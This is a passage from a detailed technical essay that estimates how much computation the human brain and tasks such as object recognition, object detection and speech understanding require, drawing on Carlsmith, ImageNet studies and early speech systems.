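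The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the flow of charged atoms through the neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich reports that his model reproduces the same firing patterns with only two equations. Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range for firing, which again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He believes that Hodgkin–Huxley is more detailed than necessary and that many computational neuroscientists would agree. His ranges for synapses, firing and learning add up to 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but he considers the inputs too rough for the factor of three to be meaningful.

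A program may not have to update every neuron at every step. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOPs, the number needed to simulate one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, only when a neuron fires. If each neuron fires once a second, that comes to 1.2e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, about a thousandth of the figure in the table.

### Spikes or time steps

The choice that moves the basic sum most is whether to charge for a synapse when nothing is happening there. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update:

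1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 FLOP = 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s

If a simulation updates every synapse each millisecond, 999 of every 1,000 updates add nothing at a synapse that receives one spike a second. In a 2009 simulation, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s, so counting synaptic updates only when spikes arrive doesn't guarantee a low total.

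The saving also depends on whether the chip can skip zeros, as it does for a network with pruned weights. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about how much computation the brain's tasks require, and counts computation per spike. Someone who plans to run a brain-like network on an ordinary graphics processor should probably count it per time step.

Shorter time steps require more computation. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. Using steps that short at every synapse would raise the total to between 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP/s. But perhaps only a few circuits need such precision, and a program could use short steps just for those.

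### One neuron as a deep network

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), by Beniaguev, Segev and London, who first published the result in 2021. They simulated in detail a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, and fed random spikes into its synapses. They then trained neural networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the cell well, and the seven-layer version explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage.

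Carlsmith worked out the network's cost from its layout. Each layer looks back over 35 milliseconds and has 128 channels, so each millisecond takes:

- first layer: 1,278 synapses × 35 ms × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million MACs
- six further layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million MACs

That makes 9.2 million MACs per millisecond, or about 2e10 FLOP/s for one cell. With 100 billion cells, the whole brain would need 2e21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

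The difficulty comes mostly from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that let in more current when the voltage around them is already raised. Spikes that arrive close together on the same branch can therefore reinforce each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

A program could avoid some of this computation by skipping inputs that are zero. At one spike a second, only about 45 of the 44,730 inputs to the first layer would be nonzero, so about 5,700 additions could replace 5.7 million MACs. This would reduce the whole network's computation by a factor of 2.7. Multiplying by 100 billion neurons also overstates the total, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small cells with comparatively few synapses. Only about 16 billion are in the cortex.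 Counting only the cortex and skipping the zeros gives 1e20 FLOP/s, which is still 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Beniaguev and colleagues present their network's size as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one could suffice. Simpler models have imitated other simulated pyramidal cells well. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variance in one cell's output with a two-layer network. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted another cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy by summing its inputs and applying a single non-linear function. The cells, inputs and tests differed, so these results don't show that a two-layer network could match the seven-layer one.

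Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a more general reason to expect a low FLOP count. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron can't have more branching points than inputs, and each branch can do only a limited amount of extra work. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear function requiring 10 FLOPs would use 1,010 FLOPs. Dividing the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own function, would raise the total to 1,120. Even a separate branch for every input would raise it to only about eleven times the original figure.

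However, this argument assumes that the program already performs operations for every input at every time step. With 1,000 synapses and one spike a second at each, about one spike arrives per millisecond, which counts as one FLOP in the lowest version of the basic sum. Calculating 100 branches every millisecond would add about 1,100 FLOPs. Dendrites could therefore raise the low estimate a thousandfold, even if they hardly affect an estimate that counts operations for every input at every time step.

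Human neurons may be harder to imitate than those of laboratory animals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) applied the same test to models of a human and a rat neuron from the same layers of the cortex. With 128 units per layer, networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. Human cells have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Estimates based on rodent cells may therefore be too low for people. However, the test compared accuracy between networks of the same size, so it doesn't show how much more computation a human cell would take.

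Predicting a neuron's behaviour is a different problem from matching its usefulness. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task suited to a seven-layer network, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

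### Choosing the wrong level of detail

The mechanistic method can be tried on a machine whose true capacity is known. NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle:

2e10 transistors × 1e9 cycles per second × 1 FLOP = 2e19 FLOP/s

The chip can perform about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. A single multiplication uses thousands of transistors, and the estimate treats each one as a separate multiplier. Real simulations have a similar overhead. When programmers simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor, their program ran at a thousandth of the 6502's speed on a computer with roughly a thousand times the clock rate.

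Counting synapses may be the same kind of mistake. Recordings show that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If many noisy neurons together represent a single quantity, as Meister suggested, less than 1e13 FLOP/s could be enough for the whole brain. Carlsmith finds this plausible and says he would have investigated it next if he had had more time.

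The method can also underestimate computation. Suppose someone treated the V100 as a single unit and counted only its messages to other chips. It can send or receive about 3e11 bytes a second. At one FLOP per byte, the estimate would be a three-hundredth of the chip's real capacity, because the chip does nearly all of its computation internally. If neurons also do complicated work internally, counting only the spikes between them would give too low a figure for the same reason.

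A model with too little detail might not do the brain's tasks, however fast it ran. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had used the map to build a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power was not the main obstacle. The map shows which neurons connect, but a simulation also needs to reproduce what each cell does with its inputs.

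So the transistor example doesn't justify dividing a brain estimate by 200,000. We know that factor only because engineers designed the chip and can say which transistors work together to multiply two numbers, and nobody can yet do the same for the brain.

### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how fast it can erase information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. For example, a computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the 81 loses information about the inputs, because other pairs of numbers also add up to 81.

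At body temperature, 310 kelvin:

- minimum energy per bit: 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules
- maximum for the brain: 20 watts ÷ 3e-21 joules ≈ 7e21 bits erased per second

An 8-bit addition or multiplication takes in 16 bits and keeps 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. If the brain did this kind of arithmetic, it could perform at most about 9e20 operations a second. If it used circuits like today's multipliers, which erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, the maximum would be about 1e19 operations a second.

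But the brain doesn't have to work like a digital chip, and a long computation doesn't have to erase anything. For example, factoring the product of two primes can take a computer centuries of processor time, but in principle it erases no information, because the product determines both primes. To turn the 7e21 into a limit on required FLOP/s, we have to assume that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that step. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both thought something like this was probably true.

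The brain's known machinery uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10 billion to 100 billion times kT, the unit of energy in Landauer's formula. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT, and the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 2e20 of these molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to about 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds these arguments more persuasive than Landauer's principle itself, and they don't really depend on it.

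The figure of 2e21 FLOP/s from the seven-layer network is just within the Landauer limit. But for the brain to do that much useful work, each ATP molecule would have to supply the energy for ten FLOPs, 100 times what Christiano thought possible. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain's tasks require 2e21 FLOP/s. A detailed simulation of the brain might still require that much, since a simulation can easily perform more operations than the system it copies.

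Energy is no help in choosing between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, because both are far below every version of the limit.

### How far experts disagree

The highest published figures are for emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain's workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost at several levels of detail:

| What the program models | FLOP/s |
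|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e18 |
| The cell's chemistry (the "metabolome") | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected that emulating a brain would require modelling it at a level of detail between individual spikes and the metabolome. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, lists the three levels they considered most plausible as requiring 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. The poll reflects the expectations of people interested in emulation, who were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Emulating a brain is also a more demanding goal than driving or recognising objects as well as a person does.

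Across all methods, AI Impacts found published estimates from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, some of which it didn't consider credible. Its own approach compares the brain with supercomputers by communication instead of arithmetic. It treats each spike crossing a synapse as a message and estimates that the brain handles 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 messages a second. The supercomputers it examined performed about 600 FLOPs for every comparable message, which implies roughly 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain. In effect, this is the basic calculation with 600 FLOPs counted for each spike crossing a synapse. It depends on the untested assumption that brains and supercomputers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic.

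Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed mainly about how far a neuron can be simplified. Anthony Zador thought something like an integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs and fires at a threshold, was adequate. Eric Jonas thought dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as simple addition. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm, argued for using the most conservative estimate until someone shows that a simpler model works. Many acknowledged that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the assumptions people were trained in, or wanting their own research to matter.

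Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the whole brain, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

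## Recognising objects: a worked estimate

Recognising objects can mean naming the main object in a photograph, finding every object in live video, or recognising anything a person could, in any conditions. People often treat these tasks as one, although the computation they require differs by a factor of a thousand or more. Neural networks already name the main object in a photograph about as well as a trained person does. No program yet recognises everything a person can as reliably as a person, so any estimate of the computation required for that is partly a guess.

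### Naming the main object in a photograph

The usual human baseline for this task comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the organisers of the annual ImageNet contest, describes a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator picked five categories and was right if the official label was among them. The contest scored programs the same way and called the share they got wrong the top-5 error. After practising on 500 photographs, the annotator labelled 1,500 new ones and got 5.1% wrong. Another annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

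Labelling took about a minute per photograph. Some photographs needed only a glance, but identifying a dog's breed could take several minutes. Confusing similar kinds, mostly of animals, accounted for 37% of the main annotator's errors, and not knowing that a category was on the list accounted for another 24%. The baseline therefore measures knowledge of ImageNet's categories as well as eyesight. With 1,500 photographs, chance alone could also move the 5.1% error rate by about a percentage point in either direction.

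Programs soon surpassed human accuracy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the contest's winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task. The team that built ResNet had already beaten people with an earlier system, which reached 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), although the textbook credits ResNet with being the first to do so. The earlier system averaged the scores of six networks, each run on every photograph and its mirror image at several sizes. The largest network performs 53 billion multiply-adds on a single view, so the whole system must have used well over 1e12 FLOPs per photograph.

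ResNet's best scores also took much more than one pass. He and colleagues enlarged or shrank each photograph to five sizes, with a shorter side of 224, 256, 384, 480 or 640 pixels, and averaged the results. A convolutional network's cost is proportional to the area of its input, so for a square photograph this takes:

(224² + 256² + 384² + 480² + 640²) ÷ 224² = 18 times the computation of one ordinary pass

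| Network | Views of each photograph | Top-5 error | FLOPs per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Ten crops | 5.71% | 2.3e11 |
| ResNet-101 | Five sizes | 4.60% | 2.7e11 |
| ResNet-152 | Five sizes | 4.49% | 4.1e11 |
| Two-branch ResNet-152 | One pass | 4.62% | 2.1e10 |

The two-branch network comes from *EnsembleNet* (2019), which split the later layers of a ResNet-152 in two and changed the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The network beat the human baseline with about a twentieth of the computation that ResNet-152 used at five sizes.

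Networks for phones need less again, but they don't all reach the baseline. MobileNetV3-Large uses 219 million multiply-adds, or 0.44 billion FLOPs, and its first guess is right for 75.2% of photographs, according to *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026). To compare that with a top-5 score, we can use the results in *EnsembleNet*, where a top-5 error of 5.0% went with a wrong first guess on 20.2% of photographs. MobileNetV3 is wrong on 24.8%. The two scaling exponents for operations per pass, 6.32 for the ResNets and 12.2 for the whole field, show roughly what it would take to close the gap:

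- 0.44 billion × (24.8 ÷ 20.2)^6.32 ≈ 1.6 billion FLOPs
- 0.44 billion × (24.8 ÷ 20.2)^12.2 ≈ 5.3 billion FLOPs

A recent network makes this range plausible. The medium version of *ReGLA* (2026), with about 10 million parameters, misclassifies 19.2% of photographs, so it should narrowly beat the baseline. ResNet-152 has 60.1 million parameters and takes 21.8 billion FLOPs. If ReGLA uses each parameter about as often as ResNet-152 does, it takes about 3.6 billion FLOPs. Carlsmith's figure of about a billion operations for EfficientNet-B2 is of the same order.

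At ten images a second, a network of 1.6 to 5.3 billion FLOPs needs 1.6e10 to 5.3e10 FLOP/s. For a round figure with some margin, take a classifier that costs 1e10 FLOPs per image:

1e10 FLOPs × 10 images per second = 1e11 FLOP/s

At 20% utilisation, that requires a chip with a peak of 5e11 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the dense 8-bit rating of the Jetson T5000 robot computer. But small networks vary widely in how well they use a chip. *Beyond MACs* (2026) found that one of its own small classifiers, LowFormer-B0, was slightly more accurate than a rival and took half as long per image on an older Jetson. Timing two networks of similar size is therefore a better way to choose between them than comparing their operation counts.

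The rate of ten images a second and the 5.1% error rate come from different experiments. People can recognise about ten images a second when the categories are familiar, but the ImageNet annotator had about a minute for each. A machine with a minute per photograph would need 1.7e8 FLOP/s, 600 times less than at ten a second. The annotator spent much of the minute per image scrolling through the list and comparing examples, so the full minute overstates the time spent seeing. Still, nobody has shown that a person can reach 5.1% on ImageNet at ten images a second.

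The baseline also overstates how well the networks of 2015 compared with people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) allowed only one guess but accepted any label that correctly described something in the photograph. Five of the researchers trained for two months, then labelled 2,000 photographs at a median of 26 seconds each. They scored 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Only the best networks of 2020 came close to the best labeller.

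ImageNet's labels make finer comparisons doubtful. The contest's organisers estimated that 0.3% were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 photographs in the validation set, which researchers usually test on, and put the share at about 12%. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show no object from any category. They also found signs that classifiers learn the data set's quirks. On single-label photographs where the original label was right, the classifier EVA-02 scored 96.9% and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%.

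So 1e11 FLOP/s is enough to match the published baseline. Matching a well-trained person under stricter scoring probably takes more. A cautious upper estimate is 4e12 FLOP/s, the computation needed to run ResNet-152 on an image at five sizes, ten times a second.

### Finding every object in live video

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and names what is inside. Its cost depends mainly on how many pixels it examines per second. YOLO-v8n, the small detector that Prashanthi and colleagues counted at 8.8 billion FLOPs per image, normally takes an input of 640 × 640 pixels. Its layers are nearly all convolutions, so the cost at any other size follows from the area:

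FLOPs per frame ≈ 8.8 billion × (width × height) ÷ (640 × 640)

The number of objects in an image hardly affects this part of the computation. The network applies the same filters to an empty room as to a crowd, and only the later step that removes duplicate boxes takes longer when there are more objects.

Objects do add to the cost if the system has to identify each one more precisely. YOLO-v8n knows 80 kinds of everyday object, so it can label something a dog but not a Kelpie. A system could cut out each box and pass it to a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 categories. At 3 billion FLOPs per box:

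required rate = frames per second × (FLOPs per frame + number of objects × 3 billion)

| Video size | Detector alone, 10 frames/s | Detector alone, 30 frames/s | With 50 objects classified in every frame, 30 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 640 | 8.8e10 | 2.6e11 | 4.8e12 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 (high definition) | 4.5e11 | 1.3e12 | 5.8e12 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 (4K) | 1.8e12 | 5.3e12 | 9.8e12 |

All the figures are in FLOP/s. The detector needs 20 times as much computation for 4K video as for the smallest video, and three times as much at 30 frames a second as at 10. In the smallest video, classifying 50 objects in every frame takes 17 times as much computation as detecting them.

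A sensible program would avoid most of that computation. An object's class rarely changes between frames, so the program can classify each object when it appears and then recheck it once a second. For 50 objects, that takes 1.5e11 FLOP/s instead of 4.5e12. The program can also run the detector on every third frame and follow the boxes in between with simple patch tracking, which Moravec rated at 10 MIPS.

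People also save computation by seeing fine detail only near the centre of their gaze and moving their eyes several times a second to whatever seems worth a closer look. A program can imitate this by running the detector on a shrunken copy of a 4K frame and on five full-resolution patches of 640 × 640 pixels. Those six passes take 53 billion FLOPs, compared with 178 billion for the whole frame, but the program may miss something small outside the patches.

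Using a more accurate detector increases computation more than using a larger image does. EfficientDet-D7, a more accurate detector from around 2020, takes 34 times as many FLOPs per image as YOLO-v8n at its normal image size. At 30 frames a second, that comes to 9e12 FLOP/s. Both designs are several years old, so a newer one can probably match either with fewer operations, if progress on detectors has been similar to progress on ImageNet.

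Human-level detection is harder to define, because "every object" has no clear meaning. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to box every visible object from ImageNet's categories. They kept finding things a few dozen pixels across, such as a sock in a picture of a fountain, that they could identify only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. Which objects got boxed therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first viewing. Without such a rule, a detector with a 4K camera might report many things that no person would notice and miss others that a person would guess.

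The second-stage classifier is also weaker than you would expect from its ImageNet score. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each box and showed it to EVA-02 by itself, accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0%. Some of the boxes contain very small objects, and a classifier trained on whole photographs relies on the background. Adding back as much background as possible without including another object raised accuracy to 77.8%, though on a smaller set of boxes. Larger cut-outs need no extra computation if the program shrinks them to the classifier's usual input size.

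At 30 frames a second, a range of 3e11 to 1e13 FLOP/s covers systems ranging from a small detector on low-resolution video to a 4K system that classifies 50 objects in every frame. These are compute budgets for what detectors do now, and they are not based on any measured human score.

### Recognising anything in any conditions

People can recognise a cup from above, a cat in a cartoon and a chair in the dark. An ImageNet score says little about this, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. Shankar and colleagues tested how much that matters with ImageNetV2, a collection that other researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. This table gives the percentage right, with one guess allowed and any correct label accepted:

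| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, inanimate objects only | ImageNetV2, inanimate objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best network tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Weakest labeller | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Best labeller on ImageNet | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Each labeller's scores on the two collections were within one percentage point of each other. All 72 networks did worse on the new collection, usually by 5 to 8 points. For inanimate objects in the new photographs, the best network made more than three times as many errors as the weakest labeller. The labellers' mistakes were mostly on animals, and all ten photographs that all five labellers got wrong showed a dog or a monkey. Of the 27 photographs that every network got wrong, 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

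These photographs weren't especially hard. For distortions and unusual pictures, the contest organisers' study gives a direct comparison, though with an old program. They sorted the errors that GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, and the main annotator made on the same 1,500 photographs:

| Feature of the photograph | GoogLeNet's errors | Annotator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
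| Filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 1 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow | 6 | 0 |
| Similar kinds, such as breeds of dog | 7 | 28 |

The filter may not have caused the annotator's single error in that row. The organisers also judged that people were better at recognising extreme close-ups, rotated pictures and partly hidden objects, but those cases were too rare to count separately.

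Current systems still have some of these weaknesses. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 photographs in which the object was a toy, a drawing or another imitation. EfficientNetV2, a classifier, was 9.8 percentage points less accurate on these than on all single-label photographs, and EVA-02 was 4.2 points less accurate. The drops for GPT-5.4 (2.3 points) and Google's Gemma 4 (1.6 points) were small enough to be due to chance, given so few pictures. General-purpose models, which learn from many kinds of pictures and text, seem to cope better with unusual depictions, although their overall scores on ImageNet's categories are much lower.

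People are less robust when they have little time. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues slightly altered photographs to fool neural networks and found that the changes could also fool people who saw the pictures only briefly. Some of the human advantage on difficult pictures may therefore come from looking longer, which a budget based on ten images a second doesn't allow for.

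Collections of deliberately difficult photographs can exaggerate the gap. Researchers often build them by keeping the pictures that networks get wrong, and networks often appear wrong because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about 36% of the pictures in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 of the 7,500 pictures in another, ImageNet-A, are mislabelled, as are at least 436 of the 18,574 in ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

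### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence on reliability comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. They cover reasoning, arithmetic and following instructions as well as vision. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

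The team tested 18 models from leading AI companies. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. On that stricter test, the weakest of a dozen models the team compared closely scored 19%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

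Occasional random slips would explain most of the drop from 97% to 86%, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Human labellers in the study by Shankar and colleagues got 97% to 99% of inanimate objects in ImageNet right, and someone who is right 98.8% of the time gets four in a row right 95% of the time. The tasks are different, but the comparison suggests that the best models now make a few times as many mistakes as careful people on easy visual questions.

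The exam is also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of questions that people can answer by looking, also includes a final step to keep it challenging for the models under test. Both tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but neither measures how often a model would fail in everyday use.

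### The cost of a vision-language model

The models in these exams are vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The operation counts of the best ones are secret, but the rule of two FLOPs per active parameter per token gives a fair estimate for an open one. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a common size and one in which Alibaba offers its open Qwen3-VL. Assume that it turns each square of 32 × 32 pixels into one token, and that an image encoder with half a billion parameters first processes the picture in patches a quarter of that size. For an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels:

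- image encoder: 4,096 patches × 2 × 0.5 billion ≈ 4e12 FLOPs
- language model reading the image: 1,024 tokens × 2 × 8 billion ≈ 1.6e13 FLOPs
- language model writing a 20-token answer: 20 × 2 × 8 billion ≈ 3e11 FLOPs

The total is about 2e13 FLOPs per image, and attention adds roughly a tenth. At ten images a second, the model needs 2e14 FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times the rounded estimate for a classifier. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would still need about half as much, because the image encoder would require the same amount of computation.

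The breadth of a general model lowers its accuracy as well as increasing the computation it needs. On the relabelled ImageNet, Qwen3-VL scored 77.0%, compared with 88.2% for EfficientNetV2 and 91.4% for EVA-02. Using a vision-language model to recognise only a fixed list of objects would waste most of the computation.

The Jetson T5000 could supply 2e14 FLOP/s at about 40% of its dense 8-bit rating, which is optimistic but possible. Generating the answers fast enough would be harder, because the chip must read all 8 billion parameters for each token if the model handles one image at a time. At one byte per parameter, it can do this at most 34 times a second, so a 20-token answer takes at least 0.6 seconds. To produce ten answers a second, the model would have to process several images together, and each answer would still arrive more than half a second after its image.

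The best models in the exam are probably much larger. Assuming one has 100 billion active parameters, it would use about 2e14 FLOPs to process the same image, or 2e15 FLOP/s at ten images a second.

| Task | Budget in FLOP/s | What the ends of the range assume | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object, 10 images/s | 2e10 to 4e12 | A small recent classifier; ResNet-152 at five sizes | Matches the published ImageNet baseline |
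| Finding every object, 30 frames/s | 3e11 to 1e13 | YOLO-v8n on small video; 4K video with 50 objects classified in every frame | No agreed human score |
| Recognising anything, 10 images/s | 1e14 to 2e15 | Vision-language models with 3 billion and 100 billion active parameters | Close, but less reliable on easy questions |

The range for recognising anything hasn't yet been shown to be enough, because no model has shown human reliability with that much computation. It may also be far more than the task needs. Carlsmith's guesses for human-quality recognition, based on his comparison with the visual cortex, are only 1e11 to 1e13 FLOP/s. A vision-language model also uses much of its computation for knowledge of language that someone looking for a cup doesn't need.

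### Too little computation or the wrong training

If the remaining errors came from a lack of computation, the budget for recognising anything would have to rise. The best network that Shankar and colleagues tested was wrong on 10.4% of ImageNetV2, and the best labeller on ImageNet was wrong on 3.5%. Under scaling curves with exponents of 6.32 and 12.2, closing that gap by size alone would take between 1,000 and 600,000 times the computation.

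Training is a more likely explanation for most of the gap. *EnsembleNet* reports that changing the loss reduced the two-branch network's first-guess error rate from 22.3% to 19.4%, at the same 21.0 billion FLOPs. Getting that improvement from a larger ResNet would have taken about 2.4 times the computation. But more data of a similar kind is not always enough. The best network in the comparison with the labellers had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram, and it still lost 5.9 percentage points on ImageNetV2.

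The results of Humanity's First Exam also suggest that training is the limiting factor. The five best models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they evidently have enough computation for these tasks, though they don't succeed every time.

Resolution is the main exception. A wisp of steam a few pixels wide may leave little trace once the model has turned a square of 1,024 pixels into one token. Reasoning for longer can't recover a detail that the image encoder has lost, which may be why it helped so little with visual questions. In the 8-billion-parameter example, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take 3.2e13 FLOPs, more than processing the image did. Doubling the image's width and height would take about 6e13 more FLOPs and give the model four times as many tokens for the same scene. Enlarging the image is also a simple way to check whether low resolution caused the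 mistakes. If the model then answers correctly every time, it lacked detail, and using more computation would help. If it still makes the same mistakes, the extra computation probably won't help.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every mistake that a few of the best classifiers still made on ImageNet under scoring that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half were correct answers that the labels had left out, but 40% were obviously wrong to a person. The team collected 68 of the clearest cases into a separate test that a good classifier should pass almost perfectly. Progress on cases like these would be better evidence of human-level recognition than another half a percentage point on the full set, where a larger network can gain by learning the labellers' habits.

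## Understanding speech: a worked estimate

Speech contains far less data per second than video. A speech program typically takes in 16,000 numbers a second from a microphone, while an image classifier processing ten small colour photographs a second takes in about 1.5 million. The computation needed to process speech depends on the task. A dictation program only has to write down the words. A program that carries out spoken requests also has to work out what the speaker means, and one that holds a conversation has to reply before the pause becomes awkward.

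### The speech programme of the 1970s

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell made one of the earliest estimates for speech and proposed a five-year research programme that would test it. The US defence research agency ARPA funded the programme. According to Raj Reddy in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the group wanted a system that accepted connected speech from many speakers, knew 1,000 words, and misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences. The system could take "a few times real-time" on a machine that ran 100 million instructions per second (MIPS). Reddy, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University took part, converts this to about 300 million instructions per second of speech. At that rate, the machine would spend about three seconds on each second of sound, and keeping up with the speaker would have required about 300 MIPS.

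*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the results from 1976. The branching factor is the average number of words the system's grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Millions of instructions per second of speech | Sentences misunderstood | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 300 | under 10% | not set |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 28 | 5% | 33 |
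| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 85 | 9% or 26% | 33 or 46 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 92 | 76% | 105 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 500 | 56% | 196 |

Harpy met the goal with less than a tenth of the computation allowed. Its designers had compiled every permitted sentence, with its possible pronunciations, into one network of 15,000 nodes. The compilation took 13 hours but happened only once. To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through the network from left to right and dropped any path that scored much worse than the best one so far. It usually compared the sound with only about 3% of the nodes.

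The same design also limited Harpy. It could recognise only sentences allowed by its grammar for searching a document collection, and each speaker first had to read about 20 training sentences. Reddy reports that word errors rose to 7% when Harpy used one set of sound patterns for all speakers, and to as much as 11% over the telephone. So 100 MIPS was a generous estimate for the task in the specification, but that task was much narrower than following ordinary speech.

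### Sphinx-II and dictation

Moravec's example for speech is Sphinx-II, which Reddy's group demonstrated in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits. It could recognize several thousand words spoken by any English speaker. In *An Overview of the SPHINX-II Speech Recognition System*, Huang, Alleva and colleagues report a 5% error rate on a 5,000-word task, the best result in that year's government tests. The speakers were reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Read speech is easier to transcribe than conversation because it comes in complete sentences with few hesitations.

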